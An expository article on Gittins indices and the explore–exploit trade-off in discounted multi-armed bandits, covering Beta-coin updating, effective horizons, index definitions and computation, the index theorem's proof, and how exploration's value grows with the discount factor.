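# Gittins indices and the trade-off between exploring and exploiting under discounting

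## Bandit problems and discounting: the background

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, learns about an option only by using it, and tries to maximize its total payoff. The options are called arms, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The Gittins index, which John Gittins and D. M. Jones introduced in the early 1970s, measures how much each arm is worth to an agent who values later payoffs less than earlier ones.

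Goldberg (2017), in *Multi-arm bandits*, gives the example of a doctoral student with one steady research project and another that has just turned up. On the steady project, the student proves nothing on one day in six, one result on four days in six, and two results on the remaining day, for an average of one result a day. From experience with similar projects, the student gives the new one a one-half chance of being congenial, yielding exactly one result every day; a one-quarter chance of being erratic, yielding nothing on two days out of three and five results on the third; and a one-quarter chance of being hopeless, never yielding anything. An erratic project averages 5/3 results a day, so the new project's expected payoff is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 5/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 11/12 of a result a day.

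A student who cared only about today would stay with the steady project, since 11/12 is less than 1. Choosing the arm with the best expected payoff on present knowledge is called exploiting. But the new problem might be the erratic kind, which does much better than the steady project over time, and the student can find that out only by spending days on it. Using an arm to learn from its results is called exploring. The steady project is the student's fallback, a known method worth a fixed amount m each period (here m = 1) that the student can always return to. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out in *Bandit Algorithms* that "one-armed bandit" in the technical literature refers to this two-armed problem, in which one arm has a known, fixed payoff.

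### What a single trial teaches

The student's starting probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) are the prior. Bayes' rule turns them into the posterior after some results. Suppose the first day on the new problem produces nothing. That rules out the congenial kind, which never has a blank day. A hopeless problem always gives a blank day and an erratic one gives it two times in three, so the posterior is 2/5 for erratic and 3/5 for hopeless, and the expected payoff drops from 11/12 to 2/3. A second blank day changes the probabilities to 4/13 and 9/13 and the expected payoff to 20/39, or about 0.51.

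Most of the theory uses a simpler arm, a coin of unknown bias that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Call the unknown chance of heads θ. The usual way to describe beliefs about θ is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, on which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The convenience of this family is that updating reduces to counting. Seeing heads multiplies the density by θ, which raises a by one; seeing tails multiplies it by 1−θ, which raises b by one. Starting from Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 1/2:

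- one success gives Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3;
- one failure gives Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3.

After s successes and f failures, the mean is (s+1)/(s+f+2). Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, applies this formula to drugs with unknown cure rates. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, suggests reading the prior's a and b as successes and failures from imaginary trials before the real ones, which helps in judging how much data it would take to outweigh the prior.

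Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected estimate after it is the average of 2/3 and 1/3, which is 1/2, the same as the current estimate. Under any prior, an agent's expected estimate of an arm after a trial equals its estimate before. The trial is useful only because the agent can act on the result. If the fallback yields 0.55 per toss, trying the coin once loses 0.05 on average. After heads, the agent keeps the coin, which is now worth 0.667 per toss, and after tails it returns to the fallback. From the second toss on, it averages at least 0.608 per toss, more than either arm offered at the start.

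Goldberg calculates the most that learning can add for N coins with uniform priors. An agent that had to pick one coin and keep it forever would average 1/2 per toss. An agent that knew every bias in advance would pick the best coin and average N/(N+1), which is 2/3 for two coins and 10/11 for ten. A good strategy that has to learn from its tosses averages something in between, and how close it gets to N/(N+1) depends on how much the early, poorly informed tosses count in the total.

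### Discounting and the effective horizon

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future payoffs count. A payoff that arrives t periods from now is multiplied by γ^t, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these discounted payoffs. Goel and Yan (2017), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, illustrate the effect of γ with two arms. The first has beliefs Beta(1, 2) and an expected payoff of 1/3, and the second has beliefs Beta(105, 105) and an expected payoff of 1/2. One more success would raise the first arm's mean to 1/2 but the second's only from 0.5 to 0.502, so nearly everything the agent can learn is about the first arm. The agent should play the second arm if γ = 0 but start with the first if γ = 1 − 10⁻⁴⁰.

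A fallback that pays m in every period, starting now, has a discounted total of m + γm + γ²m + … = m/(1−γ). The multiplier 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of future periods that matter to the agent, in the sense that receiving m forever is worth the same as receiving it for 1/(1−γ) periods without discounting.

| γ | Effective horizon (periods) | Periods until a payoff loses half its weight | Weight of a payoff 100 periods away |
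|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, where the horizon is ten periods, the first ten periods carry about 65 per cent of the total weight and all later periods carry the other 35. The horizon grows faster as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the horizon by five, while the much smaller increase from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten.

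A discount factor can be interpreted only if the length of a period is known. If γ applies to one period and the agent decides only every k periods, the factor between decisions is γ^k. An agent with γ = 0.999 per day has a factor of 0.970 per thirty-day month and 0.694 per year. Its patience in calendar time hardly changes, since its horizon is 1,000 days when calculated daily and about 34 months when calculated monthly. The yearly calculation gives 3.3 years, which is somewhat longer because a payoff at the start of a year then stands for the whole year. Conversely, γ = 0.9 per year is about 0.9997 per day. The period length matters for research because trials differ in how long they take. The same agent can look very patient when experiments give results daily and rather impatient when each one takes a year.

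The risk of being stopped has the same effect as impatience. Suppose that after each period there is a constant chance h that payoffs stop for good. The agent is still going t periods later with probability (1−h)^t, so discounting and the risk of stopping together multiply the value of a payoff at that date by (γ(1−h))^t. The agent should therefore choose as if its discount factor were γ(1−h) and there were no risk of being stopped. With γ = 0.999 and h = 0.01, the combined factor is 0.989, and the horizon shrinks from 1,000 periods to 91. Even an agent with no preference for earlier payoffs has a horizon of 1/h.

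A chance h of stopping can be treated as discounting only if it is the same whichever arm the agent uses and stopping ends the payoffs from every arm. The risk that the student's whole funding is cut therefore counts as discounting, but the risk that only the new project is cancelled belongs in the description of that arm. If the agent's choices can change h, no single discount factor describes the situation.

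These pieces are enough to settle the student's problem by hand. A first day on the new project costs 1 − 11/12 = 1/12 of a result on average. With probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 it produces five results, in which case the student knows the problem is erratic and gains 5/3 − 1 = 2/3 of a result on every later day. The weights on all later days add up to γ/(1−γ). So the day is worth spending if

(1/12) × (2/3) × γ/(1−γ) > 1/12,

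which holds when γ is above 0.6, an effective horizon of two and a half days. (If the day produces exactly one result the problem is congenial and pays the same as the fallback, so nothing is gained or lost.)

Goldberg also asks how many days that lead nowhere the student should accept before dropping the new problem. A second day sacrifices more than the first, 1/3 of a result, and has a 2/15 chance of revealing an erratic problem, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.79. A third day requires γ above 0.88. Planning several days ahead does not lower these thresholds, because every blank day makes the next one a worse bet. A student with γ = 0.7 should give the new problem one day and drop it if that day is blank. A student with γ = 0.99 should give up after eight blank days in a row, and one with γ = 0.999 after fourteen.

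### Why the direct solution becomes unmanageable

That calculation was short because only one arm was uncertain. With several uncertain arms, the standard method is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. The idea is to assign a value to every situation the agent could be in and to require these values to be consistent with one another. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the states of the n arms, where the state of a coin, for instance, is its record of successes and failures. In Weber's form, the value F of the whole situation satisfies

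F(x₁, …, xₙ) = maxᵢ { rᵢ(xᵢ) + γ Σ_y Pᵢ(xᵢ, y) F(x₁, …, y, …, xₙ) }.

Here rᵢ(xᵢ) is the expected immediate payoff of arm i, and Pᵢ(xᵢ, y) is the probability that using the arm moves it from state xᵢ to state y. The agent adds each arm's expected immediate payoff to the expected discounted value of the situation that would follow, then chooses the arm with the highest total. The other arms stay in the same state because the agent learns nothing about an arm it does not use.

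The equation solves the problem in principle, but the number of situations makes it hard to use. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, note that if each arm has m possible states, n arms together have m^n, and the work grows in proportion. If each arm is a coin tossed at most twenty times, one coin has 231 possible records, two coins have 53,361 combinations, five have about 660 billion, and ten have more than 10²³.

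The pessimism is overdone for two arms, at least now. In 1964 Steck used a Univac 1105 to tabulate the best choices for two unknown coins over 25 trials at γ = 0.95. Jacko reports solving the two-coin problem exactly, without discounting, for 1,440 trials on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, and argues that researchers commonly underestimate what direct computation can do. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of arms, so faster machines help little, and an agent comparing ten candidate methods cannot solve its problem this way.

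### How the problem was posed and solved

William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, first stated the bandit problem in 1933, before it had that name. He asked how to divide patients between two treatments while the evidence about them was still coming in. Thompson objected to the habit of collecting many observations before letting them influence anyone's treatment, and thought that using them sooner would matter most where data accumulate slowly or where "the individuals treated are valuable" (quoted by Jacko). According to Peter Whittle, whose account Jacko also relays, Allied analysts in the Second World War lost so much time to the problem that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

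In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Herbert Robbins (1952), apparently unaware of Thompson's work, posed the problem again without priors. He imagined two coins of unknown bias, with a dollar for every head, and asked how to divide a long run of tosses between them. Picking one coin at random and sticking to it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin. Robbins showed that staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails never loses more than 17.2 cents a toss in the long run. A second rule, which removes the loss in the limit, is to use whichever coin has the better average so far, except on a fixed and increasingly rare schedule of tosses reserved for each coin regardless of its record. In *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir of their collaborator, Lai and Siegmund (2018) describe this second rule as the prototype for a class of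 adaptive control methods in engineering.

Robbins judged rules by their average payoff over an unlimited number of tosses, so a bad start of any finite length didn't affect the average. Bellman's 1956 treatment had one arm with a known chance of success, one unknown arm, an infinite future and a constant discount factor, which is almost exactly the student's problem. Under discounting, a bad start does lower the total payoff. The phrase "two-armed bandit" also appeared in print in 1956, in a paper by Bradt and colleagues.

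For a long time, nobody could solve the multi-armed bandit problem because the number of states grows so quickly with the number of arms. Whittle used to tell of a distinguished researcher who, asked what he would say to news that it had been solved, replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved". Gittins and Jones had in fact solved the discounted version, in a paper they presented in Budapest in 1972 and published in 1974. They proved that the agent can compute one number for each arm, ignoring all the others, and then always use the arm with the highest number. This replaces one intractable calculation with a small one for each arm. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, stress that this is unusual, since most decision problems under uncertainty have no tractable exact solution, and they borrow Tor Lattimore's description of it as the "miraculous case".

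About a decade later, Lai and Robbins (1985) made a breakthrough on the undiscounted problem in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. They returned to the question of how to maximize the total payoff as the number of trials grows without limit. Researchers in this line measure a rule by its regret, the payoff lost up to some date compared with always using the best arm. The work led to rules whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials.

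Chakravorty and Mahajan divide the subject into a discounted tradition that descends from Bellman and a regret tradition that descends from Robbins. Jacko adds a third school, which works with trials of a fixed, known length, and distinguishes the three by their priorities. The followers of Robbins care first about eventually identifying the better arm, and only then about the rewards lost in doing so. In the other two schools, learning is worthwhile only if it is expected to increase later rewards by more than the reward given up to learn, and the size of that increase depends on the length of the trial or the discount factor.

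So an agent has to ask whether learning is worthwhile at all only if discounting or a deadline limits its future. Over an endless undiscounted future, later gains eventually make up for any finite loss from learning, and the remaining problem is to keep that loss small. A discounting agent may be right to leave a better method undiscovered, as the student with γ below 0.6 would be. The common claim that an advanced AI would seek better technology whatever its goals also depends, usually implicitly, on how patient an agent must be before research beats routine work.

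## Calculating what an untried method is worth

The doctoral student's fallback, the steady project, yielded one result a day, so the new project was worth trying for a day only if γ was above 0.6. To find an arm's Gittins index, one holds γ fixed and varies the fallback's yield until the agent is indifferent between trying the arm and never trying it. The new project's index is therefore exactly 1 at γ = 0.6. At γ = 0.9 it is 26/21, or about 1.24, so the student should try the new project unless the steady one yields more than that each day.

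The new project's expected payoff is 11/12 of a result a day for every γ. The exploration premium is the index minus this expected payoff, about 0.32 at γ = 0.9. Gittins and Wang (1992) call this premium the learning component in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* and describe it as an upward adjustment for uncertainty that the agent can resolve by using the arm.

### Three equivalent definitions

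Gittins's theorem is usually stated with a ratio. Write r₀, r₁, r₂, … for the payoffs from using one arm again and again, and τ for the number of periods before the agent quits. The index is

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where E means the expected value and τ is at least 1. The numerator is the discounted payoff the agent expects to collect before quitting. The denominator, as Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, explain, is the discounted number of times it expects to use the arm. The index is therefore the best average payoff per unit of discounted time that any quitting rule can achieve.

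The quitting rule must be a stopping time, which means it can use only what the agent has seen so far. Weber illustrates this with a rhyme by David Kendall about making toast, in which the cook should wait until it starts to smoke, "then 7 seconds less". No cook can follow that rule, because the right moment has passed by the time the smoke appears.

*Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) calculates the ratio for an arm with no randomness. The arm pays 1, 10, 1, 1 and then nothing, and γ is 1/2. Quitting after one period gives an average of 1. Quitting after two gives (1 + 5)/(1 + 1/2) = 4, and quitting after three gives 6.25/1.75, or about 3.57. Staying longer lowers the average further, so the index is 4, whereas an agent that looked only at the first payoff would have put it at 1.

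The second definition compares the arm with a fallback. The index is the m at which taking the fallback forever is worth exactly as much as using the arm for a while, under the best quitting rule, and then taking the fallback forever:

m/(1−γ) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) + γ^τ m/(1−γ)].

For Singla's arm, a fallback of 4 per period is worth 8 in total. Using the arm twice and then switching is also worth 1 + 5 + (1/4) × 8 = 8. The agent never has a reason to return to the arm after switching, since it learns nothing about the arm while using the fallback.

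In the third definition there is no fallback, but the agent pays a charge m each time it uses the arm and may quit whenever it likes. The index is the fair charge, the highest one at which the agent can still break even:

0 = max over τ of E[(r₀ − m) + γ(r₁ − m) + … + γ^(τ−1)(r_(τ−1) − m)].

With a charge of 4, Singla's arm loses 3 in the first period and makes 6 in the second, which discounts to 3.

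The three definitions agree because an agent that uses the arm for τ periods gives up the fallback for those periods. Subtracting γ^τ m/(1−γ) from both sides of the fallback equation leaves m(1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)) on the left, which is both the fallback income the agent has given up and the total it would have paid in charges. Dividing both sides by the discounted time gives the ratio.

The ratio form suits hand calculation, where the best quitting rule is often obvious, and the exact algorithms for arms with finitely many states build on it. The charge form makes it possible to prove the index rule optimal, because one can add up charges across arms. The fallback form is best for a computer, which can check whether the arm is worth trying at one value of m at a time. Scully and Terenin show why there is only one point of indifference. If the total value of the fallback rises by 1, the value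 of having both options rises by at most 1, because an agent that starts with the arm collects the fallback late or never. So if refusing the arm is best at one fallback value, it is also best at every higher one.

### A method that one trial settles

Suppose a new method pays 1 per period forever with probability p and otherwise pays 0 forever, and a single trial reveals which. The best quitting rule is plain: stay forever after a 1, and leave after a 0. With probability p the agent collects 1/(1−γ) and spends 1/(1−γ) units of discounted time doing so. With probability 1−p it collects nothing and spends one period. The ratio is

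G = [p/(1−γ)] / [p/(1−γ) + (1−p)] = p / (p + (1−p)(1−γ)).

For p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the index is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.53. The agent should therefore try the method rather than take a sure 0.5 per period, even though the method will probably fail and its expected payoff is only 0.1.

Comparing the method with a sure fallback gives the same answer. A fallback that pays 0.526 every period is worth 5.26. Trying the method gives a 0.1 chance of 10 and a 0.9 chance of returning to the fallback one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 5.26 today. Trying the method is therefore also worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.26.

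All of the premium comes from being able to quit after a bad result. An agent that had to commit to any fixed number of periods would average 0.1 per period. An agent that can quit spends only one period on a bad method but keeps using a good one indefinitely. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where G/(1−G) equals the prior odds p/(1−p) multiplied by the effective horizon. Here, prior odds of 1 to 9 and a horizon of ten periods give odds of 10 to 9, so G is again 0.526.

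A trial that takes longer is worth less. Singla's notes open with a company that makes a profit of 10 a year and could spend five years' profits on developing a cheaper process. With probability 1/2 the work succeeds and profits rise to 11 a year; otherwise they return to 10. Singla leaves open when the company should invest, but the ratio can be used to decide. The development arm pays nothing for five years and then, with probability 1/2, 11 a year forever, so its index is 5.5γ⁵/(1 − γ⁵/2). At γ = 0.9 a year the index is 4.6, well below the 10 the company already makes. Even at γ = 0.99 it is 9.97, and investing is worthwhile only when the effective horizon is longer than about 103 years. The estimate without discounting is similar, since the company gives up 50 to gain an average of 0.5 a year, which takes 100 years to recover.

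### A coin of unknown bias

One toss does not reveal a coin's bias, so the best rule for when to quit depends on the whole record of heads and tails. The index has no simple exact formula, but computing it is routine. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) describes calibration as the method researchers have long preferred. Calibration searches for the fallback that leaves the agent indifferent between taking it and trying the unknown arm, and the paper traces the method to Bellman's 1956 problem of one known and one unknown arm. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, argues that the index is neglected largely because it is thought to be hard to compute, and provides code and a procedure for computing it.

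Let the agent's beliefs be Beta(a, b), and let V(a, b) be how much better off it is with both the coin and a fallback m than with the fallback alone. Then:

1. Choose a cut-off of N tosses, and assume the agent learns nothing after that. Its best choice at the cut-off is to keep whichever of the coin and the fallback looks better, so V there is max(a/(a+b) − m, 0)/(1−γ).
2. Work backwards one toss at a time. With μ = a/(a+b), the value of each earlier record is V(a, b) = max{0, μ − m + γ[μV(a+1, b) + (1−μ)V(a, b+1)]}.
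3. If V at the starting beliefs is positive, the agent wants to try the coin and the index is higher than m. If it is zero, the index is m or lower.
4. Move m to the middle of the range that is still possible, and repeat steps 1 to 3 until the range is narrow enough.

A cut-off of one toss makes the index for Beta(1, 1) with γ = 0.9 easy to approximate by hand. After tails the mean is 1/3 and the agent leaves. After heads the mean is 2/3, and staying is worth 10 × (2/3 − m). Indifference requires 1/2 − m + 0.9 × 1/2 × 10 × (2/3 − m) = 0, which gives m = 0.636. A cut-off of two tosses gives 0.681, and three tosses give 0.695. The correct index is 0.7029. These approximations are always too low because they leave out the value of what the agent would learn after the cut-off.

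Edwards starts the search from two bounds that are quick to compute. The lower bound is the one-toss answer just worked out. The upper bound assumes that a single toss reveals the bias completely, which gives 0.760 for Beta(1, 1). Each repetition halves the range between the bounds, so eleven repetitions determine the index to within 0.0001.

The closer γ is to 1, the longer the cut-off must be. For Beta(1, 1) at γ = 0.9, Edwards reports an error of 0.0083 with a cut-off of 20 tosses and 0.0001 with 60. At γ = 0.99 the error is still 0.018 with 100 tosses, and drops below 0.001 only at 400. These figures probably overstate the error, because Edwards's printed end value includes an extra factor γ^N, although the backward steps already apply that discount. With the end value in step 1, a cut-off of three tosses is enough to reduce the error at γ = 0.9 to 0.0083. Edwards explains that short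 cut-offs work so well because an agent still using the coin after many tosses knows its bias quite accurately and has little left to learn.

Edwards calculated indices for 5,151 different records, to an accuracy of 0.0001, in just over four minutes. An agent can do this once and store the results in a table. After each toss, it only needs to look up a new index for the coin it just used.

Part of the table in Weber's slides, for γ = 0.9, follows. The column gives a and the row gives b.

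| b \ a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .7029 | .8001 | .8452 | .8723 | .8905 | .9039 |
| 2 | .5001 | .6346 | .7072 | .7539 | .7869 | .8115 |
| 3 | .3796 | .5163 | .6010 | .6579 | .6996 | .7318 |
| 4 | .3021 | .4342 | .5184 | .5809 | .6276 | .6642 |
| 5 | .2488 | .3720 | .4561 | .5179 | .5676 | .6071 |
| 6 | .2103 | .3245 | .4058 | .4677 | .5168 | .5581 |
| 7 | .1815 | .2871 | .3647 | .4257 | .4748 | .5156 |

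An untried coin, Beta(1, 1), has a mean of 0.5 and an index of 0.7029. The premium over the mean, 0.20, is large because the agent knows nothing about the coin yet. Coins with equal parameters all have a mean of 0.5, but their index falls steadily as the parameters grow, to 0.5581 for Beta(6, 6), where the premium is only 0.06.

An agent with a fallback can also use the table to decide what to do at every step. If the fallback pays 0.6, the agent should toss the untried coin, since its index of 0.7029 is higher. If the first toss is tails, the index drops to 0.5001 and the agent should leave for good. If the first two tosses are heads and then tails, the index is 0.6346 and the agent should toss again. A second tails lowers the index to 0.5163, and the agent should leave.

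Weber uses the table to show that the better-looking arm is not always the one to use. Beta(2, 3) has a mean of 2/5 and an index of 0.5163. Beta(6, 7) has a higher mean, 6/13 or about 0.46, but an index of only 0.5156. If these are two drugs, the next patient should get the one with the lower estimated cure rate, because there is more to find out about it. (The slides give the means as 3/7 and 7/15, which belong to Beta(3, 4) and Beta(7, 8). Those two have indices of 0.5184 and 0.5144, so the preference is the same.)

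If an arm's payoffs follow a normal distribution, adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the arm's index. Edwards uses this, with a similar rule for changes of scale, to reduce the whole problem to one list of premiums for each γ, even though the estimated mean can take any value. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) takes the same approach to evaluating language models, where every trial has a cost and the number of trials is limited. Its index is the current estimate minus a number that depends only on the stage reached, the cost, the limit, the amount of noise and the variance of the prior. A computer calculates these numbers in advance, so choosing an arm takes one lookup per arm.

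### Arms with finitely many states

Cut-offs and bisection are unnecessary if an arm can be in only finitely many states. Varaiya, Walrand and Buyukkoc found a method that calculates the indices exactly, one state at a time, from the highest index to the lowest. Chakravorty and Mahajan call it the largest-remaining-index algorithm and work through an example with a four-state arm and γ = 0.75. Each use of the arm yields the reward for its current state and then moves it randomly to its next state.

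| State | Payoff | Chance of moving to 1, 2, 3, 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.1, 0, 0.8, 0.1 | 21.25 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 20.372 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.2 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 0, 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 13.236 |

State 3 has the highest payoff, 30. No average of payoffs can exceed that, and quitting after one period gives an average of 30, so the index of state 3 is 30.

To find the second-highest index, the algorithm uses the best quitting rule, which is to continue while the arm is in states with higher indices than the starting state and quit when it reaches one with a lower index. Only state 3 is certain to rank higher, so the agent continues only there. Starting from state 1, it collects 16 and then, with probability 0.8, another 30 one period later. The expected discounted payoff is 16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30 = 34, the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the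 ratio is 21.25. The same calculation gives 19.77 for state 2 and 4 for state 4. State 1 has the highest of these ratios, so its index is 21.25.

Next the agent continues in states 1 and 3. It can now move back and forth between them, so the expected payoff and time are found by solving a small set of linear equations. Starting from state 2, they are 36.98 and 1.815, a ratio of 20.372. This is higher than the ratio for state 4, which is still 4, so it is the index of state 2. For state 4, the agent continues in the other three states, and the index is 13.236.

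State 1 ranks above state 2, although its immediate reward is smaller, because it usually leads to state 3. This example involves no unknown quality to learn about. The index is calculated the same way for any chance of reaching a better state, including the chance of learning that a coin is good.

Solving fresh equations at every step takes about m⁴/3 arithmetic operations for m states. Later algorithms reuse earlier calculations and need about 2m³/3, which is 500 times fewer for a thousand states. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022) improve on that count in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, although a publication they cite had considered this unlikely. Their method is the first whose work grows more slowly than the cube of the number of states. It grows in proportion to m^2.5286, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by about 5.8 instead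 of 8. Scully and Terenin call it the current state of the art. Gast and colleagues' program takes under a second for 1,000 states and under ten minutes for 15,000, on a harder task in which arms also change while the agent is not using them.

An agent with several arms can sometimes skip calculating some of the indices. If the worst state of one arm has a higher index than some states of another, the agent will never use the second arm in those states. Chakravorty and Mahajan give an example with three arms of four states each, where a method by Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum stops after finding nine of the twelve indices.

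### Why the agent should use the arm with the highest index

An arm's index is the solution to a problem with only that arm and a fallback. By the index theorem, it is still the right guide when the alternatives are nine other untried arms, provided that the arms are independent and an arm changes only when the agent uses it. Always using an arm with the highest current index then gives the highest possible expected discounted payoff. Scully and Terenin also state the converse, that a rule which sometimes uses an arm with a lower index is not optimal.

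In his own proof, Gittins swapped the order in which the agent uses the arms and compared the totals. Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, gave a proof that uses the fair charge instead.

If a gambler keeps an arm's payoffs but pays a fixed charge for each use, equal to the arm's starting index, the gambler can by definition just break even. The gambler does this by playing until the index falls below the charge and then quitting. If the charge instead drops to the new index whenever this happens, continuing becomes just worthwhile again. Weber calls this adjusted charge the prevailing charge. It equals the lowest index the arm has had so far, so it never rises, even if the arm improves.

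**No way of playing makes an expected profit.** Singla's notes divide the history of an arm into phases, each lasting until the charge next drops. Within a phase the charge is constant and equals the index at the start of the phase, so the gambler can at best break even. Leaving an arm mid-phase, while its index is above the charge, gives up a favourable position. Returning later does not make up for this, because the remaining profit has been delayed and is discounted more heavily. Since this holds for each arm, it also holds for the total, so under any rule for choosing arms the expected payoff is at most the expected charges.

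**The index rule pays the most in charges.** Suppose someone has settled in advance what every future use of every arm will produce. Each arm then has a fixed list of charges, and the gambler's choices determine only the order in which they fall due. Weber's example has two arms with these lists:

- 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3, …
- 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2, …

Discounting gives early amounts more weight, so the discounted total is greatest when the largest charges come first: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, and so on. This order is possible only because neither list ever rises. If a large charge followed a small one in a list, the gambler would have to pay the small one first. Always using the arm with the highest index produces this order. Under this rule, the gambler leaves an arm only when its index has reached a new low, so every waiting arm has an index equal to its prevailing charge.

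A player who follows the index rule never leaves an arm in the middle of a phase, so their expected payoff equals the expected charges they pay.

Putting these together, for any other rule:

payoff of the other rule ≤ charges the other rule pays ≤ charges the index rule pays = payoff of the index rule.

The theorem makes the ten-coin problem manageable. Ten coins tossed at most twenty times each have more than 10²³ joint records, but the same table of 231 entries works for every coin, and the agent needs only ten of those entries at a time. An untried method's index is the same whatever other methods the agent has, but how much the agent gains by having the method depends on the others. Weber's 1992 paper proves that the best achievable payoff is a submodular function of the set of available projects, meaning that a further project adds less to the total the more projects there already are.

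### Finding mistakes in a calculated index

An index must satisfy several conditions that are easy to check. It can't be lower than the arm's expected immediate payoff, since quitting after one period is always allowed and gives that average. It also can't be higher than the largest payoff the arm could produce. For a coin, heads must raise the index and tails must lower it, a result Chakravorty and Mahajan credit to Bellman. Edwards adds that if two coins have the same mean, the one with the longer record must have the lower index.

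Chakravorty and Mahajan also cite Kelly's proof that a coin's index never falls as γ rises, which provides a good test of the cut-off. With γ = 0.99 and a cut-off of one toss, the calculation for Beta(1, 1) gives 0.663. This must be wrong, because the index at γ = 0.9 is already 0.7029, and the cut-off is the likely cause. For normally distributed payoffs, the computer also has to approximate a continuous range of estimates with a grid. Edwards found that a coarse grid makes the index too high while a short cut-off makes it too low, so the two errors can mask each other unless one varies the grid and the cut-off separately.

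The quick bounds can reveal a mislabelled table. The entry 0.7029 in Weber's slides must belong to a coin with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), though a reader might take it to belong to Beta(2, 2), the same coin after one success and one failure. The index of a Beta(2, 2) coin would be only 0.702 even if one toss revealed everything about it.

Another check is to calculate the same index in two ways. Katehakis and Veinott showed that the index of a state equals 1−γ times the value of a problem in which the agent may return the arm to that state at any time. For state 2 of the four-state arm, that value is 81.488, and multiplying it by 1−γ = 0.25 gives 20.372, as before. Another of Chakravorty and Mahajan's worked solutions gives 20.362 because it divides by 0.454, a figure already rounded to three decimal places.

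An error of that size hardly matters, because Katehakis and Veinott also proved that if every index is accurate to within a small amount, the loss from following them is correspondingly small. The indices of Beta(2, 3) and Beta(6, 7) differ by only 0.0007, so a rough calculation could easily rank them in the wrong order, but an agent that then used the wrong coin would lose almost nothing.

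## How the worth of exploring changes with the discount factor

An arm's expected payoff does not depend on γ, but its Gittins index does. Suppose again that a new method pays 1 per period forever with probability p = 0.1 and otherwise never pays anything, so a single trial reveals whether it works. Its index, p/(p + (1−p)(1−γ)), changes with γ as follows. The last column gives the largest one-time fee that an agent with a fallback of 0.5 should pay for the trial.

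| γ | Effective horizon | Index | Exploration premium | Highest one-off price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 4.55 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 49.55 |

The index levels off because no quitting rule can average more than a good method's reward of 1 per period. Most of the rise occurs as the horizon grows from 2 to 100 periods, and longer horizons add little.

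A more patient agent should also accept a lower chance of success. With a fallback of 0.5 and an effective horizon of H periods, the method is worth trying if p is above 1/(H+1). This threshold is 1/3 at γ = 0.5, 1/11 at γ = 0.9 and 1/101 at γ = 0.99. A better fallback raises the threshold, to about 1/12 for an agent with γ = 0.99 and a fallback of 0.9.

### The price of a trial

To find the one-off price, compare the agent's total with and without the trial. If the agent tries the method, it gets 1/(1−γ) with probability p, and with probability 1−p it gets nothing for one period and then the fallback forever, which is worth γm/(1−γ). Without the trial it gets m/(1−γ). The difference is the highest price worth paying:

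[p − m(1 − γ + γp)]/(1−γ).

The same amount is a later gain minus an immediate loss. The agent loses m − p = 0.4 on average in the trial period. With probability 0.1, it then gains an extra 0.5 in every later period, and the weights on those periods add up to γ/(1−γ). The expected gain is 0.45 at γ = 0.9, which leaves 0.05 after subtracting the loss. At γ = 0.99 it is 4.95, which leaves 4.55. The gain exceeds the loss when γ is above 8/9, which corresponds to an effective horizon of nine periods.

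The most an agent should give up for the chance to try the long shot keeps growing with the horizon, while the index levels off. Between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, the index rises by only 0.07, but this amount rises elevenfold. As a share of the fallback's total reward, the amount also levels off. It is 1 per cent at γ = 0.9, 9.1 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 9.9 per cent at γ = 0.999. Even an extremely patient agent should therefore give up no more than 10 per cent of the fallback's total reward to try this long shot.

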